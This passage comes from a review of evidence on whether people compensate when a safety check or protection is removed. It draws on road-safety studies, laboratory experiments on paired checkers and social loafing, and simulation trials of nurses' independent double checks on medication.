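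Research on bicycle helmets is similarly mixed. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites a meta-analysis in which helmets reduced injuries, with limited evidence of harmful side effects. It also cites one study in which helmets made no difference to speed and another in which men, but not women, rode faster when wearing one. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, found that volunteers took more risks in a laboratory task when an eye tracker was mounted on a helmet rather than a baseball cap. The helmet couldn't protect them from anything in the task, and they believed it was only there to hold the tracker, so the result, if sound, is hard to call risk compensation.

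During the COVID-19 pandemic, people worried that face masks would undermine distancing. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* found that people stood closer to someone in a mask, but compensated only partly at best. The study also treats compensation as separate from homeostasis, since people may stand closer without trying to restore a preferred level of risk. For instance, a mask may make closeness seem more polite.

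### When people lose a protection

One experiment comes close to removing a check, because it tested the same people with and without the protection. Evans and Herman (1976) put volunteers in a stationary car at a crossing on private roads and asked them to judge the last moment at which they would still pull out in front of an approaching car. The experimenters alternated between full and restricted acceleration in the stationary car, and let the drivers practise a few standing starts before each series. The restriction reduced the drivers' safety margin by 0.50 seconds, and they responded by demanding a gap 0.37 seconds longer. They made up about three-quarters of the loss, so f was about −0.74.

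A checker who compensated to the same degree after losing an equally good partner would go from finding 70% of errors to finding about 86%. Even that impressive improvement would leave more errors than the two checkers left together. The conditions were also close to ideal for compensation. The drivers could feel the loss of power, had just practised with it, would themselves be in any crash, and could wait for a longer gap. Because the drivers switched back and forth between conditions, the experiment doesn't show whether their caution would have lasted.

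Habit may affect whether people take more care when a protection is removed. In a 2011 experiment by Aslak Fyhri and colleagues, adults who usually wore cycle helmets rode more slowly without one, while those who didn't usually wear one rode at the same speed either way. A test that only gave helmets to people who were new to them would have missed this effect. This is some reason to expect that a nurse who has long relied on a pharmacist's check will take more extra care when it is removed than comparisons with people who always worked alone would suggest.

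The evidence from repeals of motorcycle-helmet laws is less encouraging. When US states repealed these laws, motorcyclist deaths rose about as much as expected from the fall in helmet use and the protection helmets give. Riders who stopped wearing helmets evidently didn't ride much more carefully. The data convincingly rule out the possibility that riders fully made up for the lost protection by taking more care, and a larger rise in deaths than expected is somewhat more likely than a smaller one. If so, people may have ridden more once they no longer had to wear a helmet, or wearing one may have reminded them of the danger.

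The repeals involved far more people than the crossing experiment, and real deaths, but they are a poor match for a removed check because riders could choose to keep wearing helmets. Those who stopped presumably felt the least need for a helmet, so they would probably be the least worried afterwards. A nurse whose hospital drops the pharmacist's review has no such choice. Like seat belts, helmets also limit the harm from a crash, and drivers seem to respond weakly to gaining or losing such protections.

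Small cars seem to show the opposite pattern. Drivers in a crash between two small cars were 2.35 times as likely to be seriously injured or killed as those in a crash between two large ones. But crashes between small cars were so much rarer that they caused 30% fewer injuries and deaths per registered car, after adjusting for drivers' ages. Taken literally, this means drivers more than made up for the extra danger of a lighter car. But the comparison is between different people, and those who like to drive fast may well choose larger, more powerful cars.

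### Sweden changes sides

On 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right. Police recorded 157 accidents nationwide that day, far fewer than usual, although many people had expected heavy casualties. Accidents stayed low for weeks. Iceland switched the following year and saw a substantial drop in deaths. Wilde and others took the Swedish case as a demonstration of risk compensation, arguing that drivers felt less safe and so drove more carefully than the real danger required.

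The extra caution, if that is what it was, didn't last. Motor insurance claims reportedly fell by 40% and returned to normal within six weeks. Vrolix cites an estimate that accident rates took a year to return to their earlier level, and Wilde put it at about a year and a half for deaths. These figures may differ because minor accidents returned to normal sooner than fatal ones. An anxious nurse's extra checking might fade as quickly.

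But it is unclear how much of the fall was due to caution. Popular Science reports that the government lowered speed limits when it made the switch, after years of publicity. Drivers also expected others to make mistakes, so someone who turned into the wrong lane was more likely to meet a driver who was ready for it. The annual totals don't separate these causes. Sweden recorded 1,077 traffic deaths in 1967, 18% fewer than in 1965, but people still drove on the left for the first eight months of 1967.

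The switch itself may also have made the roads safer. Before 1967, nearly all Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left, which suits driving on the right but creates blind spots when driving on the left. Roesel (2017), in *The causal effect of wrong-hand drive vehicles on road safety*, built a comparison group from other European countries to match Sweden's accident figures after the switch, then compared the two before it. He estimated that driving on the right reduced deaths, injuries and accidents by about 30%. On this account, Sweden removed a hazard, and drivers went through a few weeks or months of unfamiliarity.

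Roesel's result makes the later rise in deaths puzzling, since a better view of the road should have lasted. Drivers may have used some of the improvement to go faster, as Peltzman would predict. But the number of cars was also growing, and deaths per 100,000 cars continued to fall. So neither the drop in deaths nor the later rise cleanly measures vigilance. The low number of accidents in the first days is better evidence that people can cope with a sudden, well-publicised danger for a short time, at least when speed limits are lowered.

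### Taking away road markings

Some towns have adopted shared space, a street design that removes kerbs, signs and road markings so that drivers feel less certain and slow down. Speeds and casualties have reportedly fallen on these streets, but designers change the whole layout at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall comes from removing the markings. In a driving simulator experiment, drivers entered curves faster when the road had clearer markings, which is consistent with markings affecting speed.

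A crosswalk marking can also make people feel safer without protecting them much. Over five years, Herms (1972) recorded 177 pedestrians hit in 400 painted crosswalks and 31 in 400 unpainted ones. Even after allowing for their heavier use, the painted crosswalks were about twice as dangerous. Pedestrians apparently felt safer in them, while drivers took no more care. Some of the difference may come from the locations, since cities choose where to paint crosswalks. Still, a painted crosswalk of this kind has something in common with the goldfish check on hospital wards. If people rely on a check that catches almost nothing, removing it could improve detection even if they become only modestly more careful.

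### How checkers differ from drivers

Drivers who misjudge a risk may die in the crash, whereas an error that a checker misses usually harms someone else. This weakens the checker's motive to take more care when a protection is removed, but some motive remains because most nurses care what happens to their patients and fear blame. Peltzman's theory includes a similar case, in which drivers gain from going faster and pedestrians bear part of the risk.

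The chapter on Science Serving Society argues that a likely but minor penalty influences people more than a remote catastrophe, so the prospect of a $20 fine controls drivers' speed better than the risk of death does. For a pharmacist, the likely minor penalty may be a nurse's telephone call about a wrong dose. Removing the nurse's check makes each of the pharmacist's mistakes more dangerous, but it also stops the calls, so the pharmacist could end up taking less care.

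Drivers also get more feedback than checkers do. Braking too late gives a driver a fright, but checkers usually feel nothing when they miss an error and may never hear about it.

Finally, a driver can always make up for weak brakes by slowing down enough, but a checker may still miss some errors however slowly they work. In the earlier example, two checkers each found 90% of the easy errors and 50% of the hard ones, and together they caught 87% of all errors. Even if the remaining checker found every easy error, they would also have to find 74% of the hard ones to match that figure alone.

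## Laboratory experiments on people who share a checking task

Psychologists have studied shared checking by giving volunteers the same material to check alone or with a partner. The experimenters usually plant the errors, and a computer often logs what each person looks at. Most of these experiments compare people who have a partner with people who never had one. Using them to predict the effect of removing a reviewer therefore requires assuming that someone who loses a partner comes to behave like someone who always worked alone.

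### Two people watching the same system

In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, students monitored a simplified flight simulator with an automated aid, either alone or in crews of two. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the details. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions, but the gauges and the map were always right. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions, and the 48 crews did no better than the 48 people working alone. If each person misses 31% of events, two people working independently should both miss only about 10%.

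The experimenters didn't measure where crew members looked, so it is unclear whether the crews made less effort because they shared the task. Other explanations are possible. Co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, only the pilot could press the response buttons, and both crew members may have found the same events easy to overlook. Whatever the reason, removing the co-pilot would apparently not have led to more missed events.

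Skitka also tested remedies that a manager might try after removing a check. Telling people that they must verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference, and neither did an on-screen reminder. Training people about the typical errors reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but they missed as many unannounced events as before.

Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin measured effort directly, using a simulated chemical plant in which volunteers ordered supplies, exchanged coolant and supervised an automated process. Volunteers had to click on two readings to verify one of the automation's decisions, so the computer recorded every check. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey) describes a 2007 experiment by Domeinski and colleagues in which people who believed that a crewmate was also supervising the process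 made fewer checks than people working alone. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) reports the same result with 46 volunteers, and those who checked less were also more likely to miss an unexpected failure. But in both experiments, people working alone checked so thoroughly that pairs had little room to improve on them.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 volunteers supervise, alone or in pairs, an automated process that made 144 decisions. People working alone fully checked 112 decisions on average, while each member of a pair checked 85. Together, the two members of a pair checked 125 different decisions, but the difference between 125 and 112 was small enough to be due to chance.

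The pairs fell short because each person checked less, and overlap between their checks explains none of the shortfall. Two people who each check 59% of decisions independently would together cover 83%, or about 119 of the 144, and the pairs did slightly better than that. If each member had checked 78%, as people working alone did, the pair would have covered 95%. A pair covers less than one person checking 78% alone once each member's rate falls below about 53%. The volunteers came close to that point, but the effort model predicts a larger drop, to 44%.

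Having a partner doesn't always reduce a person's effort. *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (Bertović, 2016) describes a 2011 study by Marold in which people put more effort into supervising an automated system when they heard that their partner might be loafing. Removing such a partner may also remove the extra effort.

### Expecting individual feedback

In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, members of pairs each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. The study also included pairs whose members expected feedback on their individual performance. These people monitored the system and detected failures about as well as people working alone, and their pairs outperformed a single person. Manzey and colleagues had earlier found that the same expectation reduced loafing. In both studies, the feedback was due only after the task, so it can't have taught anyone to check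 better. The prospect of an individual assessment must have been enough to maintain their effort.

Individual feedback makes a second checker more valuable, so removing one does more harm. In the plant simulation, if both members of a pair worked as hard as people do alone, losing one would reduce coverage from 95% of decisions to 78%. If the pair had eased off, coverage would fall from 87% to 78%, provided the remaining person returned to full effort. An organisation that already records what each checker finds and misses should therefore expect less extra effort from those who remain, because they had eased off less.

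### What the second checker can see

When people check in sequence, the second checker may be able to judge how reliable the first is. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, studied this with a routine error-checking task. According to Bertović, students looked for 12 planted errors in transcripts, either alone or in series with a fellow student, a faculty member or a computer. Those who followed a highly reliable checker spent less time and missed more errors than those working alone, but those who followed a less reliable one did not. The effort model predicts this pattern, which suggests that losing a good upstream checker restores more effort than losing a poor one.

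A colleague's reputation seems to affect checkers less than the quality of the colleague's work. In one of Bertović's experiments, people checked a colleague's evaluation of images from materials testing, which had found only 66% of the flaws. Some heard that the colleague was highly experienced, but they did not check less carefully, probably because they could see the mistakes. Everyone in this experiment was a second checker, so it can't show how they would have worked alone.

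Cymek and Manzey (2022) adapted the chemical plant simulation so that two people checked the quality of chemicals one after the other, while each also did other tasks. According to Cymek's later summary, second checkers who saw the verdicts of a highly reliable partner checked much less than people working alone and missed more defects. They didn't put the effort they saved into the task only they were responsible for. First checkers didn't check less when they knew that a colleague would see their verdicts. When the second checker couldn't see the first one's verdicts, neither reduced their checking. In both versions, pairs found more defects than people working alone.

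If these results carry over to removing a review layer, downstream checkers who used to see a reliable colleague's verdicts are the most likely to become more vigilant. Blinded checkers have little reason to change because they never relied on those verdicts.

### Cymek's simulated mammograms

Cymek's 2024 experiments tested whether the same pattern appears when people have only one task. Each volunteer searched the same 320 images in four blocks of 80. One image in ten contained a target, and the full set had 36 targets and 92 harmless letter Fs. Volunteers saw four images at a time, in a frame that turned yellow after 24 seconds and pink after 36. They had no time limit, but were told to find every target while keeping pink frames to a minimum.

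Volunteers logged in together in pairs, and the second inspectors waited about eight minutes for the first images, which supposedly came from their partners. The computers weren't connected. Cymek later calculated the pairs' results by combining the marks of two people who had searched separately.

In the first experiment, 20 people worked alone, 19 were first inspectors and 21 were second inspectors. The second inspectors were blinded, and everyone in a pair believed that only the pair's combined result would count. This gave them an opportunity to loaf, but they searched about as thoroughly as people working alone, who uncovered 88.6% of each image, compared with 89.5% for first inspectors and 87.5% for second inspectors. Search times didn't differ significantly either. People working alone spent about 8.0 seconds on each image, and members of pairs averaged about 7.7.

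In each block of nine targets, people working alone found 3.58 on average, first inspectors 4.47 and second inspectors 4.10. These differences could be due to chance. Together, a pair found 6.38 targets, or 71%, and this advantage over people working alone was too large to attribute to chance. Between them, the two inspectors uncovered 98% of each image. Pairs also raised more false alarms, averaging 3.0 over the session compared with 1.6 for a person alone.

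Cymek compared the 71% of targets that pairs found with the share two people would find if they worked independently and each did as well as someone working alone. The paper puts this benchmark at 64.93%, but its figures give 63.7%. People working alone missed an average of 5.42 of nine targets, or 60.2%, so two such people would both miss 36.3%.

The pairs beat the benchmark because their members each found more targets than people working alone. The first inspectors found 49.7% of the targets and the second inspectors found 45.6%. If their detections had been independent, the pairs would have found 72.6%. They found slightly less than that, so the two inspectors tended to miss the same targets only a little more often than chance would predict.

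In the second experiment, which had 19 people in each group, second inspectors saw a supposed partner's correct marks in the first three blocks and none in the fourth.

| Measure | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of each image uncovered | 88.7% | 91.3% | 87.3% | 98.5% |
| Seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Targets found in the last block, of nine | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 6.06 |
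| False alarms over the session | 1.58 | 3.84 | 0.42 | 4.28 |

Second inspectors raised about a quarter as many false alarms as people working alone. All 27 of the colleague's marks they had seen were correct, which may have led them to demand more evidence before marking anything themselves. A second inspector who loses a colleague's marks might therefore raise more false alarms. The totals cover the whole session, so they don't show whether false alarms rose once the marks stopped.

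First inspectors spent longer on each image, found more targets and raised more false alarms than people working alone. None of these differences was statistically significant, but if they are real, removing a later inspector would make the first one faster and less likely to report a target, whether or not one was present.

The pairs in this experiment found 67.3% of targets, more than Cymek's benchmark of 62.8% for two independent people. That benchmark is based on how people working alone did over all four blocks, and using only their last block lowers it to 58.6%. But the pairs weren't typical nonblinded pairs, because the second inspectors saw scripted marks instead of the real first inspectors' marks. The real first inspectors found only about 45% of targets, and Cymek suggests that second inspectors might work harder if they could see their partner missing so many.

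The volunteers' ratings of their own effort reflected these differences poorly. In the second experiment, all three groups had the same average rating, 5.89 out of 7. When asked whether they had worked as hard as they would have alone, second inspectors averaged 5.2 and first inspectors 6.1, a difference that just missed significance. Managers who remove a check may therefore learn little by asking the remaining staff how carefully they are working.

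### Why some pairs beat one person and others don't

*Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine experiments from outside health care, most of fair quality. Two came from aviation, three from chemical manufacturing and four from psychology. Two people did not detect errors better than one in any of them.

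Cymek's later results weaken that conclusion, because pairs in both of her experiments found nearly twice as many targets as people working alone. The plant simulation may also have missed a real advantage. Its pairs checked 11% more decisions than a person alone, but 36 volunteers were too few to establish whether that difference was real.

The tasks also differed in how much a second person could add. In the plant simulation, one diligent person could check nearly everything, whereas people searching alone for a faint letter missed most targets. The effort model also predicts that pairs gain more on harder tasks, so losing a partner should matter most on tasks that one person does badly.

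The two people also need to work independently. McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025), in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, had 198 people look for misrouted trains in a 32-minute simulation. Those who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together. People were also more accurate when matching pieces of information than when analysing and combining them. Everyone worked in pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how either kind of pair compares with one person, but it suggests that an organisation loses less by dropping a joint check than an independent one.

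### When the partner is a machine

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) describes the experiment mentioned earlier, in which people inspected circuit boards after a robot had checked them. Each of the four blocks contained 80 images and 24 defects. The robot appeared to mark every defect in the first three blocks but missed five in the last. A comparison group inspected the same images without marks, while the robot supposedly worked on other boards.

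People working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects, compared with 3.30 for people working with the robot. The groups didn't differ significantly in how long they searched or how much of each board they uncovered, so those with the robot seem to have looked without paying full attention.

The robot made people less attentive, but people and the robot together still did better than people alone. In the last block, the robot correctly marked 19 of the 24 defects and the person found 3.3 more, for a total of 22.3, provided that the person left the robot's correct marks in place. People working alone found about 19.3 per block. If people relaxed just as much with a worse robot, they would do better without it only if it missed more than about 58% of defects. They would probably relax less once they noticed how much it missed.

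An earlier experiment in Skitka's report gave a similar result. In it, 80 students monitored the flight simulator, either with or without the automated aid. Students without the aid were far more vigilant about the six events it didn't announce. They missed an average of 0.18 of these events, while students with the aid missed 2.44. But across all 100 events, students without the aid gave fewer correct responses, averaging 83.7 compared with 88.7 for those with it.

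### When errors become rarer or more common

Removing an upstream checker also leaves more errors for the next person to find. In the best-known experiment on error rates, by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Becker and colleagues note that later studies found the same effect in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers.

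People find more targets when targets are common. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the same 141 people found 58% of targets when half the images contained one and 40% when a tenth did. They also reported a target in 2% of the empty images when targets were common and 0.4% when they were rare. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detect each kind of target better the more common it is.

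Signal detection theory separates two possible reasons for such a change. If H is the share of targets a person reports, F is the share of empty images in which they report one, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′ measures how well a person can tell targets from harmless items, and c measures how much evidence they demand before reporting one. Calculated from the group averages, d′ was about 2.3 when targets were common and 2.4 when they were rare, while c was about 0.9 when targets were common and 1.5 when they were rare. People were therefore just as able to recognise a target when targets were rare, but less willing to report one.

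People's willingness to report a target seems to depend on how common they believe targets to be. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which volunteers received false feedback that some of their correct "no target" answers were misses. The volunteers became more willing to report targets, although the true rate hadn't changed. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that expectations based on experience affect searches differently from those based on instructions. Warning nurses that more bad orders are coming may therefore affect them differently than encountering those orders would.

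Without feedback, the effect can disappear or reverse. Caruso and colleagues cite a study in which people missed a larger share of road hazards when hazards were rare, but only if they received feedback. Another study found the same among both novices and experts identifying a type of blood cell. When people classify items one at a time without feedback, making a category rarer can lead them to define it more broadly. For instance, someone who sees few faulty parts may start rejecting parts they would previously have passed.

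If this also works in the opposite direction, a checker who suddenly sees many bad orders might start accepting borderline ones. That is speculative, and in visual search, withholding feedback usually only removes the low-prevalence effect. Still, this possibility is a reason not to count on a higher error rate to make people more vigilant, especially in jobs where they rarely learn what they missed.

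Error rates would also change only modestly. Removing an upstream checker who corrects 45% of errors makes errors 1.8 times as common for the next person, compared with five or fifty times in the experiments above.

### From these comparisons to an actual removal

The comparisons give rough forecasts if a person who loses a partner comes to perform like someone who always worked alone. In the table, f is the compensation measure from road safety research, where −1 means full compensation, 0 means no change in behaviour, and a positive value means the response adds to the loss.

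| Experiment and measure | Both checkers | Remaining person, no change in behaviour | Person who always worked alone | Implied f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant simulation, decisions checked of 144 | 125 | 85 | 112 | −0.7 |
| Circuit boards, robot leaves, defects found of 24 | 22.3 | 15.8 | 19.3 | −0.5 |
| Mammograms with marks, first inspector leaves, targets found of 9 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 | about 0 |
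| Mammograms with marks, second inspector leaves, targets found of 9 | 6.1 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Blinded mammograms, first inspector leaves, targets found of 9 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| Blinded mammograms, second inspector leaves, targets found of 9 | 6.4 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 0.5 |

In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, pairs who expected no individual feedback did no better than one person, which implies an f of about −1. The possible values of f therefore range from full compensation to a response that makes the loss worse. The positive values are the least certain because they depend on differences between pair members and people working alone that may be due to chance.

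The plant simulation gives some reason to doubt the forecast of strong compensation. Over the 48-minute session, people working alone gradually checked more decisions, while members of pairs checked fewer. Someone who lost a partner at the end would have spent the session learning to check less. They might return to the level of people working alone, either immediately or after some time, or they might not change.

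Few experiments give a person a partner and then take the partner away. Cymek's second experiment withdrew a partner's marks without warning. The robot experiment withdrew even less, since the robot still marked 19 of the 24 defects, and people had little reason to suspect that it had become less reliable.

Another of Bertović's experiments is more relevant to an announced removal, at least for people who check before the removed layer. In it, 29 people, most of them trainees in materials testing, evaluated ultrasonic images of copper canisters for spent nuclear fuel. Each person did the task twice, once believing that they were working alone and once believing that a colleague would repeat the work after them. The order varied, so some people expected a second inspection the first time but not the second. Participants put in the same effort either way, although Bertović had predicted that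 they would put in less when they expected a second inspection.

This suggests that an upstream checker may not respond to losing a downstream colleague, and so may not make up for any of the loss. But the colleague was imaginary, and the volunteers had no history of relying on them to catch mistakes. A technician who has worked with the same reviewer for years would have a stronger habit of relying on that reviewer.

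## Simulation trials with nurses

Few of the people in those experiments checked things for a living, and some of their partners were imaginary. Simulation trials come closer to the conditions on a hospital ward. Practising nurses give drugs to simulated patients, often with a real colleague, while investigators plant errors and record which ones the nurses catch.

Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, had 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses treat a simulated adult with sepsis. They randomly assigned 21 pairs to give insulin, which hospital policy required two nurses to check, and 22 pairs to give the sedative midazolam, which needed only one. Each scenario contained a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight and a vial of the wrong drug. The wrong dose was caught by 33% of pairs in the double-check group, compared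 with 9% in the single-check group. All of the double-check pairs caught the wrong vial, compared with 54% of the single-check pairs.

These results look almost too good. If two nurses each had an independent 9% chance of catching the wrong dose, only 17% of pairs would catch it, and the same calculation for the vial gives 79%, but the real pairs did better than both figures. One likely reason is the choice of drugs. Koyama's 2020 review of double checking in hospitals notes that nurses may check insulin more carefully than midazolam, whatever the policy. Also, only two pairs in one group and seven in the other caught the wrong dose, which is compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage for double checks to a very large advantage.

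The trial is more useful as evidence that some errors are harder to catch than others. Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020), in *What are we doing when we double check?*, explain that a nurse can spot a wrong vial by comparing its label with the order, but needs clinical knowledge to see that a dose is wrong. They doubt that people switch easily from mechanical comparison to that kind of thinking mid-check. If a test contained equal numbers of the two errors, single checks would find 31.5% on average. Independent pairs would be expected to find 53% if all the errors were equally hard to catch, but calculating each kind separately gives 48%. The five-point difference arises entirely because the errors that are hard for one nurse are also hard for the other.

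In a small simulation at a UK children's hospital, 21 nurses gave medicines both alone and with a colleague. They noticed 49 of 76 planted problems alone (64%) and 37 of 42 in pairs (88%). Two nurses checking independently, each catching 64%, would together catch 87%, so the results show no sign that nurses were less vigilant in pairs, although 42 problems are too few to rule it out.

### The same nurses alone and in pairs

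The randomised trial of independent double checks mentioned earlier, published in March 2026, is much larger. It involved 82 nurses from two children's hospitals, working in pairs in 41 two-hour simulations. In each simulation, the nurses gave some sets of medications after a single check and others after an independent double check. The order of the conditions and the medications assigned to each were randomised. Because the same nurses worked under both conditions (a crossover design), a difference between the conditions can't come from one group having better nurses. Across 1,160 doses, the nurses had 640 chances to detect a planted error, and they caught the error in 72.2% of them.

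The table compares the results with the same kind of independence benchmark that Cymek used. For all nurses, the benchmark is 1 − 0.337², or 88.6%.

| Nurses | Found alone | Found in pairs | Independence benchmark | Shortfall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% | 10.9 |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% | 25.7 |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% | 4.0 |

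Overall, pairs missed 22 of every 100 errors, while lone nurses missed 34. After statistical adjustment, the pairs' detection rate was 11% higher, with a plausible range of 1% to 21%. This advantage came from the experienced nurses, whose adjusted detection rate was 26% higher in pairs. For early-career nurses, the adjusted rate was 2% lower in pairs, with a range from 14% lower to 11% higher. The six-point drop in the table is therefore weak evidence that a second check made them worse, but they clearly gained much less from it than they should have. Chance would not often produce such a large difference between the two groups.

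The benchmarks assume that both nurses in a pair had similar experience. If a pair had one nurse from each group, its benchmark would be 90.1%. The experienced nurses' shortfall would then widen to 7.6 points and the early-career nurses' would narrow to 23.1, which is still larger.

### How much could shared difficulty explain?

If no checker became less vigilant, the shortfall in the table must equal the variance of the miss rate across errors, so we can calculate how much the errors would have to differ in how often they are missed.

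Modest differences in how hard the errors were to find could explain the experienced pairs' shortfall of 4.0 points. A shortfall of that size would arise if a lone nurse found half the errors 83% of the time and the other half 43% of the time, which is a smaller gap than the one between the wrong vial and the wrong dose in the trial by Douglass and colleagues. The shortfall could also be chance, since the plausible range for experienced pairs extends to 86.8%, just above the benchmark. Either explanation could account for the shortfall without these nurses relying on each other at all.

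To account for all 10.9 points in the whole sample, the errors would have to differ much more in how easy they are to find, with lone nurses finding half of them 99% of the time and the other half 33% of the time. A spread like the one in the earlier trial would account for about five points.

Shared difficulty alone cannot explain the early-career nurses' result. If every nurse found the same 73% of errors and missed the same 27%, a second nurse would add nothing, and pairs would find 73%, six points more than they did. That gap may be chance, but without reduced effort or some other interference between the nurses, even a result of 73% would require their misses to overlap perfectly. Real errors are rarely that clear-cut, so some such interference probably affected these pairs.

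On the THERP scale, the experienced pairs had a weight of 0.17, slightly above moderate dependence. The whole sample had a weight of 0.49, almost exactly high dependence. The early-career pairs fall outside the scale because they missed more errors together than one of them missed alone.

### What happened to the first checker

The investigators measured social loafing by comparing the errors nurses found when checking alone with those they found as the first of two checkers, when they knew a colleague would check again. Early-career nurses found 73.0% of errors when checking alone, which was 26% higher than their rate as first checkers. This implies that they found about 58% as first checkers.

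In *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (2026), Westbrook, who led the trial and campaigns against mandatory double checks, writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs. Pairs caught more errors than lone nurses, though a reader could easily conclude the opposite from this wording. The 10% evidently describes the individual first checker, whose detection rate would have dropped from about 66% to 60%, while the joint detection rate rose to 78%. This figure supports the claim that nurses relax a little when someone else will check, but not the claim that independent double checks are useless.

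The first checker's loafing also does not explain most of the early-career shortfall. If both nurses had eased off to catching 58% of errors each, and their misses had been unrelated, they would together have caught 82%, but they caught 67%. Of every 100 errors, the first nurse missed 42, and the second apparently caught only about nine of those, or roughly a fifth. Some of the errors the first nurse missed were presumably harder than average to catch, and the second nurse may also have relaxed.

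These figures bear most directly on removing a downstream check, because they show how nurses check with and without a colleague checking after them. If the second check were removed and first checkers carried on as before, the detection rate across all nurses would fall from 78% to about 60%. If first checkers returned to their solo rate of 66%, the hospital would recover a little over a third of that loss. Early-career nurses would recover all or nearly all of their loss. Experienced nurses would go from catching 82.5% of errors in pairs to 63.2% alone, so more than twice as many errors would get through.

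Fylan, Lawton and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)*, describe a British feasibility study that makes single checks the default but encourages newly qualified and agency nurses to consult a colleague about a specific point, such as a complex calculation. This fits hospitals' tendency to assume that newer staff need the most support. If the simulation is right, however, experienced nurses lose more when the second check is removed. But a short consultation differs from a full double check and may help newer nurses more, because they still prepare and check the drug themselves.

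The trial provides less evidence about removing an upstream check. A second nurse may have a low detection rate because the errors left to her are harder to catch, rather than because she lacks effort.

### Why nurses might ease off when volunteers don't

This result conflicts with the laboratory evidence. Cymek's first inspectors worked at least as hard as people who worked alone, and Bertović's participants made the same effort whether or not they expected a second inspection.

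Inexperience alone is a poor explanation, because most laboratory volunteers had no professional experience of the task and still didn't loaf when they checked first. It is more plausible that being less experienced than their partner matters. A nurse two years into the job may assume that a senior colleague will catch whatever she misses, while Cymek's volunteers had no reason to think their partner was better than they were. If the nurses did assume this, they were wrong, because early-career nurses found more errors alone than experienced ones did. A trial could test this explanation by pairing early-career nurses with either a senior or another junior, since they should ease off only with the senior.

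Deference could make double checks less effective. Koyama notes that a junior nurse may not correct a senior one, and that the investigators saw this in the trial by Douglass and colleagues. ISMP adds that one person can easily dissuade a colleague who suspects an error. This explanation fits the second nurse best, because that nurse would have to contradict a colleague's work. It could explain why the second check added so little in early-career pairs, but it less easily explains why the first checker found fewer errors.

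The first checker might still keep quiet because querying a dose that turns out to be correct is embarrassing in front of a colleague, and leaving a doubtful case to the second nurse feels safe. In Cymek's task, by contrast, a false alarm was just a wrong mark on a computer. If this explanation is right, first nurses look as carefully as before but need more evidence before they speak up, which in signal detection terms raises c and leaves d′ unchanged. They should then also query fewer correct doses, so counting unnecessary queries alongside missed errors would distinguish this from inattention.

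The nurses, unlike Cymek's volunteers, worked with a real colleague, which may also matter because a visible partner makes the second check feel more certain. But a partner's presence can't be enough on its own, since the experienced nurses came close to the independence benchmark in the same kind of simulation. An independent check may also make the first nurse less accountable by hiding that nurse's findings from the second. This is hard to reconcile with Cymek's blinded experiment, where first inspectors didn't ease off even though their work was equally hidden.

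That leaves relative experience, perhaps combined with reluctance to speak up, as the best explanation. The evidence for it is indirect, and the loafing result comes from a secondary analysis of one trial. It would be unwise to assume that every earlier checker relaxes when a colleague checks after them, or that a hospital would regain the lost effort by removing the later check.

### Frequent errors and short sessions

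The trial gave nurses more than one chance to catch an error for every two doses. Given the low-prevalence effect, the solo detection rate of 66% may be too high for an ordinary shift, which would make removing a check look safer than it is. The trial may also understate how much nurses rely on each other, because a second checker who has found nothing for weeks has more reason to trust the first. It would then also understate how much more carefully nurses might check after a layer is removed.

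The nurses also knew that investigators were watching, which probably made them more careful in both conditions and may have led them to do the double check more strictly than usual. Westbrook reports that nurses overwhelmingly considered independent double checks unfeasible on busy wards, and observers have rarely seen them there. A hospital that abolishes its double-check rule may therefore be removing a much weaker check than the one in the trial, so the experienced nurses' 19-point loss is more like an upper estimate for that hospital.

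The crossover design includes something close to an announced removal, because nurses who started with double checks later had to check alone. But the reported rates combine their results with those of nurses who worked in the opposite order. Both conditions also had to fit into two hours, which is too short for anyone to develop or lose a habit.

Children's hospitals have required double checks for decades, so the experienced nurses had probably worked the longest with a second person to catch their mistakes. They were also the worst at checking alone. Years of shared checking may have taught them to leave part of the job to a colleague, or they may have relied on familiarity with the drugs and skipped steps that newer nurses still followed. If shared checking is the cause, their solo detection rate might improve after a few months of single checks, and the trial would then overstate the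 long-term drop in detection from removing the second nurse.

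## Hospitals and pharmacies that dropped or reassigned a check

Several hospitals have stopped requiring a second nurse to check certain drugs. Their experience could show whether nurses who have shared this job for years become more careful once they do it alone, which a two-hour simulation can't show. But the answer depends on what the second nurse was doing before.

### What nurses do when the rules require two of them

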